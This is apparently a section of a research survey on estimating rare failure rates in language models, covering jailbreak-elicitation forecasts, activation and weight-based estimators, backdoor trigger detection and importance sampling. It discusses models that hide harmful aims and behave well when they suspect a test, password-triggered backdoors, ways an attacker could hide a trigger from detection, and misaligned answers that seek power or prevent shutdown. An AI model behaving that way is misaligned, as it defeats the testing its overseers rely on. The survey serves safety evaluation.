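The main experiments concerned harmful information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each chemical or topic, another model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the information. Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models and their base versions (the models before safety training) on 100 to 1,000 of these queries, then forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries.

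A second set of experiments used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job. Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the worst system prompt was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that would give it more power or prevent its shutdown.

The log-normal method, included for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the test scores. The table converts the average errors into factors, so 10 means that a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

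| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: worst query | 47 | 235 |
| Harmful information: share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Harmful information: chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned answers: worst system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned answers: share of system prompts above 50% | 11 | 13,000 |

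The straight-line method did better than the log-normal method throughout, and by a huge margin when forecasting the share of queries above a threshold. In the log-normal method, the many harmless queries determine the shape of the tail, and its forecasts of that share got worse with more test data. It also underestimated the worst query, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

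An average error factor of 47 is large, but the errors were very uneven. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of these misses may not matter in practice, because the probabilities were often tiny. The forecasts for misaligned answers look far better partly because some system prompts already produced those answers in the test. The error factor for the worst prompt rose from 1.1 to 1.5 in cases where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not.

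Real users can get dangerous information in many wordings, so the probability of one specific wording understates the risk. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key technical term. Their forecasts for the worst query were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the actual value. But if fewer than ten queries had produced a hit after 100 answers, they increased the sample to 500 answers per query. A tester who has to sample answers therefore needs to see the failure on about ten queries before extrapolating. In that setting, the method can forecast how a failure grows with scale, but it cannot detect one that has never appeared.

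### Ten points and a familiar population

Using only the ten highest scores keeps ordinary queries from distorting the estimate of the tail, but it leaves little data. When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 10,000 queries, they were typically off by a factor of about 140 with 100 test queries and 19 with 1,000. Both forecasts used ten scores, but those from the larger test were further into the tail.

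Even if the scores follow a Gumbel tail, sampling noise alone gives a slope estimated from ten points a relative error of about a third or more. In the example above, the forecast for 100,000 queries falls from 1.7% to 0.5% if the score grows a third more slowly with each tenfold increase in queries, and rises to 4.4% if it grows a third faster. The forecast for a million queries is even more uncertain.

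The case for a Gumbel tail is fairly weak. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls regularly as training increases. If elicitation probabilities have a ceiling well below 1, the line will overestimate the highest ones. They suggest testing which of the three extreme value distributions fits best. This seems sensible, but ten points would rarely be enough to tell.

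A bigger problem is that the forecast only works if the new queries come from the same population as the old ones. In these experiments they did, because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses a jailbreak that works 90% of the time, while the rest follow the line. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these jailbreaks, in which case the ten highest scores would give no sign of them. A deployment with 90,000 queries would receive about nine. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model, and that they tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. Extending the line to a billion queries a day would go well beyond that evidence.

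Even rough forecasts can be useful. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap attacking model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

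### Triggers that no search will reach

Some failures have no milder forms that could serve as a warning. An example is the model that misbehaves only when its input contains an exact password. If the password is five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about ten million years.

The Alignment Research Center argues that searching for inputs that cause failures, and training the model not to fail on them, can't establish that the model is safe. Users may try inputs the testers did not consider, and attackers may search with more resources than the testers had. A model that conceals harmful aims might also behave well whenever it suspects a test. Such a model would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally, so its probability of catastrophe would be higher than an honest model's, but these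 mistakes could be too rare for a search to find.

The Center instead proposes looking for structure inside the network that would make a catastrophe possible. Suppose the catastrophe detector flags an action only if 20 internal features are all strongly active, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. A tester can obtain this estimate by studying each feature separately, without finding an input that activates all 20. But if one unusual topic activates all 20 together, the true probability could be as high as one in 100, so the tester also needs to know how the features are related.

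### Predicting a rare token from activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test with known answers. They used transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) with one, two and four layers. They chose a deliberately simple failure event, in which the model's most probable next token was one particular target, given random input from a stated distribution. One such distribution produced strings of hexadecimal characters. They focused on targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

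Each estimator was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually produce no example of the target. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion runs per distribution, which was feasible only because the models were tiny.

Quadratic logit decomposition is their main method for extrapolating from activations. A logit is the score a model gives to each possible next token, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable. The method works as follows:

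1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the last activation for each, a list of 512 numbers from which the model calculates all its logits.
2. Whiten the activations, which means shifting, rotating and rescaling them so that every coordinate has the same spread and no two are correlated.
3. Choose a direction that favours the target token. Split each activation into a, its component along that direction, and b, everything else.
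4. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs, to make n² artificial activations.
5. Estimate the probability as the share of these combinations in which the target has the highest logit.

With 65,536 real activations, step 4 produces about 4.3 billion artificial ones, as many as the runs used to compute the reference values. The logits are linear in the activation, so for a given b, the values of a that give the target the highest logit form a single interval. A computer can therefore count the recorded values of a inside each interval and add up the counts, instead of checking every artificial activation.

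Mixing components from different inputs is valid only if a and b are independent. Whitening removes the correlation between them, but uncorrelated quantities can still become extreme together. Suppose one input in 1,000 makes a very large and b very large in magnitude, with b equally likely to be positive or negative. The correlation is zero. Suppose also that the target wins only if a is very large and b is ordinary. No real input has this combination, so the true probability is zero. Quadratic logit decomposition combines the large values of a with ordinary values of b from other inputs and gives an estimate of about one in 1,000.

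Wu and Hilton found that their activation methods beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which here searches for input text that makes the target likely. The comparison makes importance sampling look somewhat better than it would in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to known answers that a tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that without this adjustment, the searches often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zero estimates but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

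### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu replaced the recombination step with multilevel splitting. Splitting is awkward for text because changing one word can alter everything that follows, but activations are continuous, so they can be changed by small amounts.

Their method whitens the recorded activations and fits a probability distribution to them. It draws artificial activations from this distribution and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest competing logit. A score above zero means the model would output the target. The stages then work much as in subset simulation, except that the gradient of the fitted distribution steers the perturbed copies towards typical activations. Scoring a copy requires only the last step of the network, from activation to logits, so it takes less computation than rerunning the whole model. However, the method takes more computation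 than quadratic logit decomposition because the stages must run one after another.

Parulekar and Liu tested splitting on the same models and input distributions, with 256 target tokens. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition on the one- and four-layer models. On the two-layer model, splitting did better on one measure and tied on another. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better at all three sizes because its errors were mostly overestimates.

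Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Across the estimators, the standard deviation of the errors ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or from a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. Uncertainty in the reference values explains little of this spread. Even for a probability of one in a billion, where the reference run would contain only about four examples, the reference value has a relative error of about 48%. A single estimate could therefore be badly wrong even when the method does well on average.

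The main source of error appears to be a mismatch between the fitted distribution and real activations. The method fits a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve, to each of the 512 coordinates separately. The choice of tail is critical this far from typical values. Under a bell curve, the chance that a single quantity exceeds six standard deviations is about one in a billion. Under a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance, it is about 290,000 times higher. In tuning experiments, using a bell curve typically increased the loss about fivefold. Even with the heavier tails, the method gave some severe underestimates, most visibly on the hexadecimal inputs, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to the tails of the fitted distribution.

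Fitting the coordinates separately also assumes that they are independent, so splitting has the same weakness as quadratic logit decomposition. Parulekar and Liu argue that the assumption is at least explicit here and that a better distribution could replace it. A harder problem to fix is that some artificial activations may not correspond to any possible text, in which case the estimate includes failures that could never happen. A tester could check by looking for text that produces similar activations, but the method was meant to avoid that kind of search.

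### Estimates from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the center's shift in 2025 to a more concrete goal, predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can. The center's researchers have since done this for one simple kind of network, without running the network on any input.

One approach is to describe the distribution of inputs mathematically and calculate how each layer transforms it. The simplest version assumes that the activations at every layer follow a normal distribution, and calculates only their means, variances and correlations. This can be very inaccurate in the tails. For example, if a neuron receives a standard normal input and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, its output exceeds 4 about once in 31,600 inputs. Approximating the output with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance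 gives a probability about 90,000 times too low.

The approximation works better in a wide network with random weights, because each neuron adds up hundreds of these outputs and such sums roughly follow a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, improve it by tracking cumulants. The first cumulants of a distribution are its means, the second are its variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how it departs from a bell curve. The method computes exactly how multiplying activations by a weight matrix changes the cumulants, and uses a series approximation for nonlinear operations such as ReLU. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but reduces the error.

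Wu and colleagues' main test networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights, and took random inputs drawn from a normal distribution. At some levels of accuracy, their method needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that plain Monte Carlo required. They also prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, this advantage grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLU, which the main experiments used.

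The gains for rare events were larger. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with roughly the computation needed for N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with a relative error below 30%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 1,100N samples for the same accuracy. The method uses fewer arithmetic operations, but the current code is often slower than sampling because nobody has optimised it.

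This is an estimate of a rare event that nobody has observed, which makes it the clearest success of the approach so far. But the networks were untrained and had random weights, so they contained no deliberate behaviour or hidden triggers. Training can create very important combinations of neurons that the low-order cumulants miss. The Center suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which combinations to track and updating that advice throughout training, but has not yet shown that this works.

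The broader programme rests on a conjecture that the Center calls the matching sampling principle. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, the principle is that an algorithm that exploits the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. Even if this is true, it may not help with rare failures. For a failure probability p, the average squared error from N samples is about p/N. Always estimating zero gives a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. An algorithm could therefore match sampling on this measure while ignoring every failure this rare, so the results on rare events matter more for safety than the average accuracy.

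*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's eventual aim, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and keep training the model until that estimate is acceptably low. Accuracy matters even more in this use, because training could lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors instead of making the model safer. The plan therefore calls for an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it.

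### Reading a trigger from the weights

Security researchers have the more limited goal of finding out whether someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Their test models have been trained, unlike the Center's random networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes weight analysis as a powerful way to detect backdoors. This method extracts numerical features from a network's weights and looks for anomalies that suggest tampering. How visible a backdoor is depends on the task and the network. A network that needs its full capacity for a complex task has little room for a backdoor that leaves its normal performance intact.

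*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) goes further and recovers part of the trigger without running the suspicious model. Its experiments use models fine-tuned, or trained further, to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. A statistic calculated from the weights often ranks one of the phrase's tokens first in the vocabulary. The vocabulary had 49,152 tokens in most experiments and 151,665 for the largest model, so chance can't explain these hits.

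This is close to what the password example requires, but an attacker who knows the statistic can suppress the signal during training without making the backdoor any less effective. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a sophisticated attacker has not planted a backdoor. The method is also designed to detect deliberately planted phrases, and there is no particular reason to expect an accidental failure to produce the same signal.

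Finding a trigger makes the failure rate much easier to calculate. Suppose a trigger phrase appears in one request in ten million and the model misbehaves half the time when it does. The backdoor then contributes one failure per 20 million requests. The tester can estimate how often the phrase appears from ordinary text, and can measure how often it makes the model misbehave with a few hundred runs that contain it. If an attacker chooses when to use the phrase, the risk depends only on how often the phrase makes the model misbehave.

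### What takes the place of failures

| Method | Evidence used | Main assumption | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the ten highest scores | Elicitation probabilities of test queries | The tail keeps its shape and new queries resemble old ones | Claude models, up to 500,000 queries |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Activations on ordinary inputs | Two parts of an activation are independent | Transformers with one to four layers |
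| Splitting in activation space | Activations on ordinary inputs | The fitted distribution is right far into its tail | Transformers with one to four layers |
| Cumulant propagation | Weights and a formula for the inputs | Departures from a bell curve are small and simple | Untrained networks, mainly four hidden layers of 256 neurons |
| Trigger detection | Weights of a fine-tuned model | The backdoor leaves a recognisable mark | Fine-tuned language models with planted triggers |

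Only the forecasts of Jones and colleagues have been tested on harmful behaviour in commercial language models. They are the most practical choice when the likelihood of harm varies gradually across queries, as it often does with requests for dangerous information. They cannot predict a failure triggered by the password, because the ten worst ordinary queries would contain no evidence of it.

The activation methods also start from ordinary inputs. If the password produces activations unlike those from any ordinary input, a distribution fitted to ordinary activations may give them far too little probability, or far too much. The single-token tests provide little evidence about whether this happens, because their targets were outputs that small models produce naturally on rare inputs, not behaviour that someone had hidden.

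Methods that work from the weights could in principle find the password, since the weights must store the rule that recognises it. Researchers have used such methods to estimate small probabilities accurately in untrained networks. In models with planted backdoors, they can often find the trigger but do not estimate a rate. None of these researchers has yet estimated the probability of a hidden behaviour in a trained language model from its weights alone.

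## How are rare failure rates of language models measured by making the failures more common?

A language model assigns an exact probability to every token it might produce. A tester can therefore sample answers from an altered copy that fails often, and calculate how much the alteration changed the probability of each answer. In 2026, four research groups used altered copies to estimate failure rates so low that measuring them directly would take a great many samples. Some groups reweight the failures they sample and others extrapolate from them, and the two methods give wrong estimates in different circumstances.

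### Two ways back to the original model

Reweighting is importance sampling with the altered model as the proposal distribution. As with other long rollouts, the weight of an answer is a product of ratios. Each ratio is a token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original model starts to comply with a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts, the altered model does so half the time, and the two behave identically after that. Every harmful answer then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 400 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are harmful, the estimated rate for the original is 0.4 × 0.002, or 0.08%. The relative error is about 4%. Sampling from the original model would take about 830,000 answers to reach the same precision.

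Extrapolation requires an alteration whose strength can be adjusted. The tester measures the failure rate at strengths where it is high and extends the trend to zero strength, which is the original model. If the rate falls from 10% at a strength of 0.6 to 1% at 0.4, the same trend gives 0.1% at 0.2 and 0.01% at zero. This method requires no weights, but it relies on the trend continuing at strengths where nobody has measured the rate.

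### Reweighting harmful answers

The 10,000-answer experiment, in which Llama-3.1-8B eventually gave a harmful answer to 74% of requests, took about three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues wanted to estimate the underlying probabilities from fewer answers. They proposed sampling from a copy of the model whose internal activations they shift while it runs, so that it refuses less often. Harmful answers stay rare if the shift is too weak, but if it is too strong, the copy writes harmful answers that the original almost never would, and the importance weights vary wildly.

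Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the original model. In the first, the altered model writes only the first few tokens and the original finishes the answer. Every later token then has a probability ratio of exactly 1, so the weight depends only on the opening tokens. The second mixes some of the original's probabilities into the altered model's at every token. If the original has a 10% share, no single token's ratio can exceed 10, but the product of the ratios over a long answer still can. In a defensive mixture, which draws each whole answer from one model or the other, the same share limits the whole answer's weight to 10.

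To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues sampled answers to a tenth of the requests under many random settings. They then picked the setting that gave the highest probability to the harmful answers, counting each answer by its weight. This step, the refitting step of the cross-entropy method, produced one proposal for all requests. For each of the five models, the proposal had a lower error than the fixed strengths they compared it with.

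Estimates from 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

The direct counts can't confirm that estimates that low are accurate. A request with a true rate of one in 10,000 produces one harmful answer on average in 10,000 attempts, so its count has a relative error of about 100%. The comparison also left out requests with a count of zero, which biases the remaining counts upwards. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, and if it does, the measured rate is at least ten times too high. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the estimates are accurate for rates above about one in 1,000, but weak evidence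 for lower rates.

Angell and colleagues also tested harmless but leading questions, 20 for sycophancy, such as agreeing too readily with the user's opinion, and 20 for inventing facts, such as details about a nonexistent species of octopus. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer fault.

### New wordings and new requests

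Because each estimate takes little compute, researchers can test many wordings of the same request. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 0.15% with the worst of 25 rewordings. The lower rate is too small to check by counting failures in sampled answers. Angell and colleagues checked the higher estimates on 100 requests by drawing 100 new answers to each original request and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate.

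| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

Because the answers were new, lucky draws in the earlier estimates can't explain the difference.

They then used the estimates to forecast the risk from queries they had not tested. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

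1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of tested queries have a probability of harm above 10%, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries also exceeds 10% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Angell and colleagues split 7,725 rewordings at random, estimated F from 30% of them, and closely predicted the highest probability of harm among the rest.

This test was easy because almost every "unseen" query was a new wording of a request already in the tested set. With 25 rewordings per request, a random 30% sample has only about a one in 7,500 chance of not including at least one of that request's rewordings. The formula also gives a zero chance of any query worse than the worst one tested. The straight-line forecast of Jones and colleagues does not have this limit, but it mostly relied on the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates in that forecast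 instead, which would cover harmful answers in any wording.

### A straight line between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026) introduced logit-path extrapolation in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They used Qwen 3 4B and a variant of it that seldom refuses. At each token, they blended the two models' logits, giving the original model a weight of α and the variant a weight of 1 − α. They found that when the compliance rate was below about 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as α rose.

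The method starts near the original model and moves towards the variant, running 10 rollouts at each setting, until at least half of the rollouts at a setting comply. It then moves back towards the original, running up to 100 rollouts at each setting, and stops when none comply. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extends the line to α = 1.

The test used harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had not complied with in 100 attempts. Each method had to distinguish the requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. Logit-path extrapolation did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts. However, the test measured only how well each method ranked the requests, so a method whose estimates were all 100 times too high would have scored just as well.

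It also beat importance sampling, but the comparison put importance sampling at a disadvantage. Pernice and Aranguri drew their importance samples from the fully altered variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep the proposal close to the original.

The line can give too low an estimate, as a reader's comment on their post explains. Suppose the original model calls users a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the variant says "numbskull" constantly and "buffoon" almost never. As the tester mixes in more of the variant, only "numbskull" becomes more common. Extending the line back to the original model therefore gives a rate of about one in a million, but the true rate of insults is 11 times that.

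### One batch instead of several

Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, replaces the series of measurements with a single batch of answers, each labelled with the judge's verdict. Their running example is the model trained not to compare secret passwords with an ordinary equality test. They wanted to know its failure rate before and after that fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning made the equality test less likely, and ALE amplifies it by reversing that change. The number α sets how far the reversal goes, with −1 giving the fine-tuned model, 0 the base model, and positive values going beyond the base model. Suppose the equality test has a probability of 0.1% under the fine-tuned model and 1% under the base model. Each increase of 1 in α multiplies its odds by about ten, so the probability is about 9% at α = 1 and 51% at α = 2.

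**Locate.** The best place to measure is where failures are common but their rate is still climbing steadily, because the curve flattens as the rate approaches 100%. To find this place without labels, ALE measures D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the amplified model and the base model, from token probabilities alone. If amplification changed nothing except the failure rate, raising it from q to P would give

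D = P ln(P/q) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − q))

When P reaches 1, D equals ln(1/q), where q is the base model's failure rate. If the base model failed once in 10,000 answers, D would level off at 9.2, and a tester could calculate the failure rate from that plateau without judging any answers. In practice, amplification also changes which failing answers the model writes. This raises the plateau and makes the implied rate too low.

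ALE therefore uses the formula only to estimate the rough shape of the curve. It draws about 128 unlabelled answers at each of a range of settings and converts each D into a rough failure rate. It then finds stretches where the logarithm of that rate rises linearly, and measures at the top end of the highest stretch, which was α = 4.5 in the password example.

At that setting, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, a rate of 12%. Extrapolation also requires the slope of the log failure rate with respect to α, which ALE estimates from the same failures. Each failing answer has a score, which is the rate at which its log probability changes with α and can be calculated from the token probabilities. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so its log slope is the average of their scores, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if the only two failing answers have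 probabilities of 8% and 4% and scores of 2 and 5, the slope is (8 × 2 + 4 × 5)/12 = 3. A simple average over the sampled failures already includes these weights, because more probable answers are sampled more often.

The estimated rate at any other setting β is then

P(β) = P(α\*) × exp[(β − α\*) × slope]

where α\* is the measuring point. If the slope in the password example were 2, the base model's rate would be 0.12 × e⁻⁹, or about 1.5 in 100,000, and the fine-tuned model's about 2 in a million. Errors in the slope grow with distance. From 4.5 to −1 is 5.5 steps, so a slope that is wrong by 0.2 changes the answer by a factor of three.

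Using the scores gives more accurate estimates than dividing the same number of labels among several settings. On 32 estimates that both methods could produce, the score-based slope from one batch of 1,024 labels was typically off by a factor of 1.35, compared with a factor of 2.11 for a line through four settings with 256 labels each.

### Accuracy and cost

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's extrapolations with direct counts of failures for 41 combinations of model and task, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Twenty-nine of the combinations involved short expressions like the password comparison, and 12 involved whole functions from CWEval, a benchmark of security-sensitive coding tasks. The extrapolation was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of the 41 combinations.

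They also tried two kinds of reweighting. One reweights ALE's own batch, and the other uses the selection procedure of Angell and colleagues, which requires labelled pilot answers, to choose a separate proposal. On short expressions, the second kind was the most accurate, with a typical error factor of 1.19 against 1.36 for extrapolation, but it used 56,100 labels against ALE's 14,300. ALE also drew about 36,000 more answers without labelling them, so it saves much more judging than generation. Saving on judging matters little when a simple program can judge the answers, as here, but a lot when the judge is an expert or a large model.

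### When each correction fails

The methods differ more clearly on the whole functions because these can fail in several ways. Each row of the table is one model on one task. Coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the failures sampled under amplification. The last three columns show the estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is perfect.

| Coverage | Direct failure rate | Extrapolation | Reweighting ALE's batch | Reweighting a tuned batch |
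|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 61% | 0.11% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| 82% | 1.4% | 1.11 | 1.28 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 94% | 0.009% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 96% | 0.43% | 1.47 | 1.37 | 1.22 |
| 97% | 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 2.9% | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 0.72% | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
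| 100% | 0.81% | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

One of the reweighted estimates is always the closest when coverage is 90% or more, and extrapolation is always the closest when coverage is lower. Reweighting can be 77 times too low when the batch lacks the failures that matter, or 11 times too high when one of them appears once with a huge weight. Extrapolation's largest errors are smaller, but it was eight times too low in one case and five times too high in another because the log rate did not follow a straight line over the whole range.

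The evidence from the poorly covered rows is weak. In the second and third rows, the direct counts rest on five and eight failures, all from code that loaded a file safely but did not handle one kind of error, which the benchmark counts as a security failure. The fine-tuning had targeted unsafe loading, so reversing it presumably brought back mostly unsafe loading. If so, the extrapolation mostly tracked unsafe loading while the direct count measured unhandled errors, and the ratio of 0.86 was partly luck.

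A tester using the method would not know the coverage, because measuring it requires the large direct count that the method is meant to avoid. ALE therefore reports the extrapolated rate and uses the reweighted one as a cross-check. In the first row, the two rates differ by a factor of 100, which is a clear warning. In the third, both are far too low but differ by only a factor of three, so the cross-check gives little warning.

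ALE gives no estimate when more than half the batch fails, because the curve has probably started to flatten. This happened on one further task, where 698 of 1,024 answers failed. Extrapolation would have given estimates 11 times too high for one model and 71 times too high for the other, while both kinds of reweighting were within 6%. Reichherzer and colleagues added the rule after drawing the direct counts for this task, so the 37 out of 41 is slightly too favorable, and would have been 37 out of 43 without the rule.

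Stronger amplification can make both extrapolation and reweighting less accurate. In a separate test with 35 estimates, only six extrapolations were accurate to within a factor of three when measured one step above ALE's chosen point. Reweighting was still that accurate for all 35 at two steps above. At three steps, one reweighted estimate was 283 times too low because a single answer that had supplied 99% of the estimate at two steps no longer appeared.

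### Training a proposal to cover the failures

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. A proposal under-covers a failure if it gives that failure too little probability compared with the original model, even if it makes failures as a whole much more common. They split the squared relative error of a reweighted estimate from N answers into two parts:

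(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that fail, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures. It is zero if every failure becomes more likely by the same factor.

Suppose a model has two equally common kinds of failure, and half the proposal's answers fail. If the proposal produces both kinds equally often, 100 answers are enough to estimate the failure rate with a relative error of 10%. If 99.5% of its failures are of one kind, χ² is about 49 and the same precision takes about 10,000 answers. A batch of 100 would contain about 50 failures and have a 78% chance of containing none of the other kind. The estimate would then be about half the true rate.

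Iterative unalignment trains a copy of the model to keep both parts small. A surrogate score, which tends to rise as the event gets more likely, pushes the copy towards the event. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model and gets stronger when the effective sample size of the training batch drops below a target. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that meeting this target does not guarantee coverage.

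The surrogate does not have to match the failure exactly, but it should cover every important kind of failure. For example, a surrogate for estimating how often an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data could reward all delete commands. This would waste samples on harmless attempts, but a surrogate that rewarded only one route to the deletion could miss failures that happen by other routes.

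Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events consisted of a particular token appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For these events, the researchers could calculate accurate reference values by adding up the model's probabilities for the token at each step.

The standard was an estimate within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs. Plain Monte Carlo meets this loose standard with enough samples to expect about three occurrences. For 50-token texts and probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, plain Monte Carlo needed about 92 million samples on average, compared with about 1,100 for the trained proposal. Even including training, the trained proposal was about 950 times more efficient.

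The gains were much smaller for events that required three tokens. The table shows results for GPT-2 Small with 10-token texts, where a gain below 1 means plain Monte Carlo was more efficient.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples from the trained proposal | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens in a set order | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 |
| Three tokens in a set order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |
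| Three tokens in any order | 1 in 12,400 | 37,162 | 640 | 0.6 |
| Three tokens in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

Events where the target tokens can appear in any order are harder because the proposal has to cover every ordering. Real failures probably resemble these events more than single tokens, since a model can delete a database or reveal a secret in many ways. In these tests, Yang and colleagues could simply reward the target tokens, but real failures lack such an obvious surrogate.

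### Longer tasks and closed models

All these methods require the token probabilities of both the original and the altered model. Developers can get these for their own models, and anyone can get them for models with published weights. An outside auditor who can only send requests to a commercial model and read its answers cannot use these methods.

The experiments also used small models, mostly with eight billion parameters or fewer, and most outputs were short. ALE's functions, for example, were typically 17 to 91 tokens long. None of the four groups tested an agent that carries out a task over many steps. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations with a simulated user, but do not test them.

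Reweighting is very difficult on long outputs because small mismatches accumulate. A proposal that keeps 95% of the effective sample size on 50-token answers would keep only about 0.005% on a 10,000-token agent run. Altering only a few decisive steps would help, but the tester would have to know which steps those are. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that extrapolation could work on any test with a pass or fail result, including long conversations. Extrapolation doesn't require multiplying ratios, but nobody knows whether the log rate stays linear in such tests.

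Each of these experiments also estimates a failure rate for one fixed prompt at a time. Altering the model makes bad answers to a given prompt more common, but it does not make dangerous prompts more common in the test, so it would not expose a hidden failure that occurs only when the prompt contains an exact password.

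## How can a rare-failure estimate be checked?

Testers use importance sampling, splitting or extrapolation when plain Monte Carlo would need too many rollouts, so they usually can't check an estimate by counting failures. A method that misses the main kind of failure can still produce stable, plausible estimates with weights that look normal. Several checks are available, but the more certain ones tend to be less realistic.

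### Problems with a known answer

The most certain check is to run the estimator on a problem where a formula gives the exact failure probability, such as the policy that fails when a standard normal disturbance exceeds 4. The tester can make the failure as rare as necessary and still know its exact probability. Raising the threshold to 6, for example, lowers it to about one in a billion. Yang and colleagues' single-token events provide similarly accurate reference values for language models.

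These problems take little computation, so a tester can repeat the estimate thousands of times and look at the whole spread of errors. The average alone can mislead, as in Kanjilal and Bect's example, where a few very high estimates balanced many that were far too low.

Passing such a test shows that the mathematics and code are correct and that the method can handle the difficulties in the test problem, but the real policy may present others. A useful test problem therefore includes features that often make these methods fail, such as several failure regions of unequal size, many random inputs or a misleading score.

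### Very large direct counts

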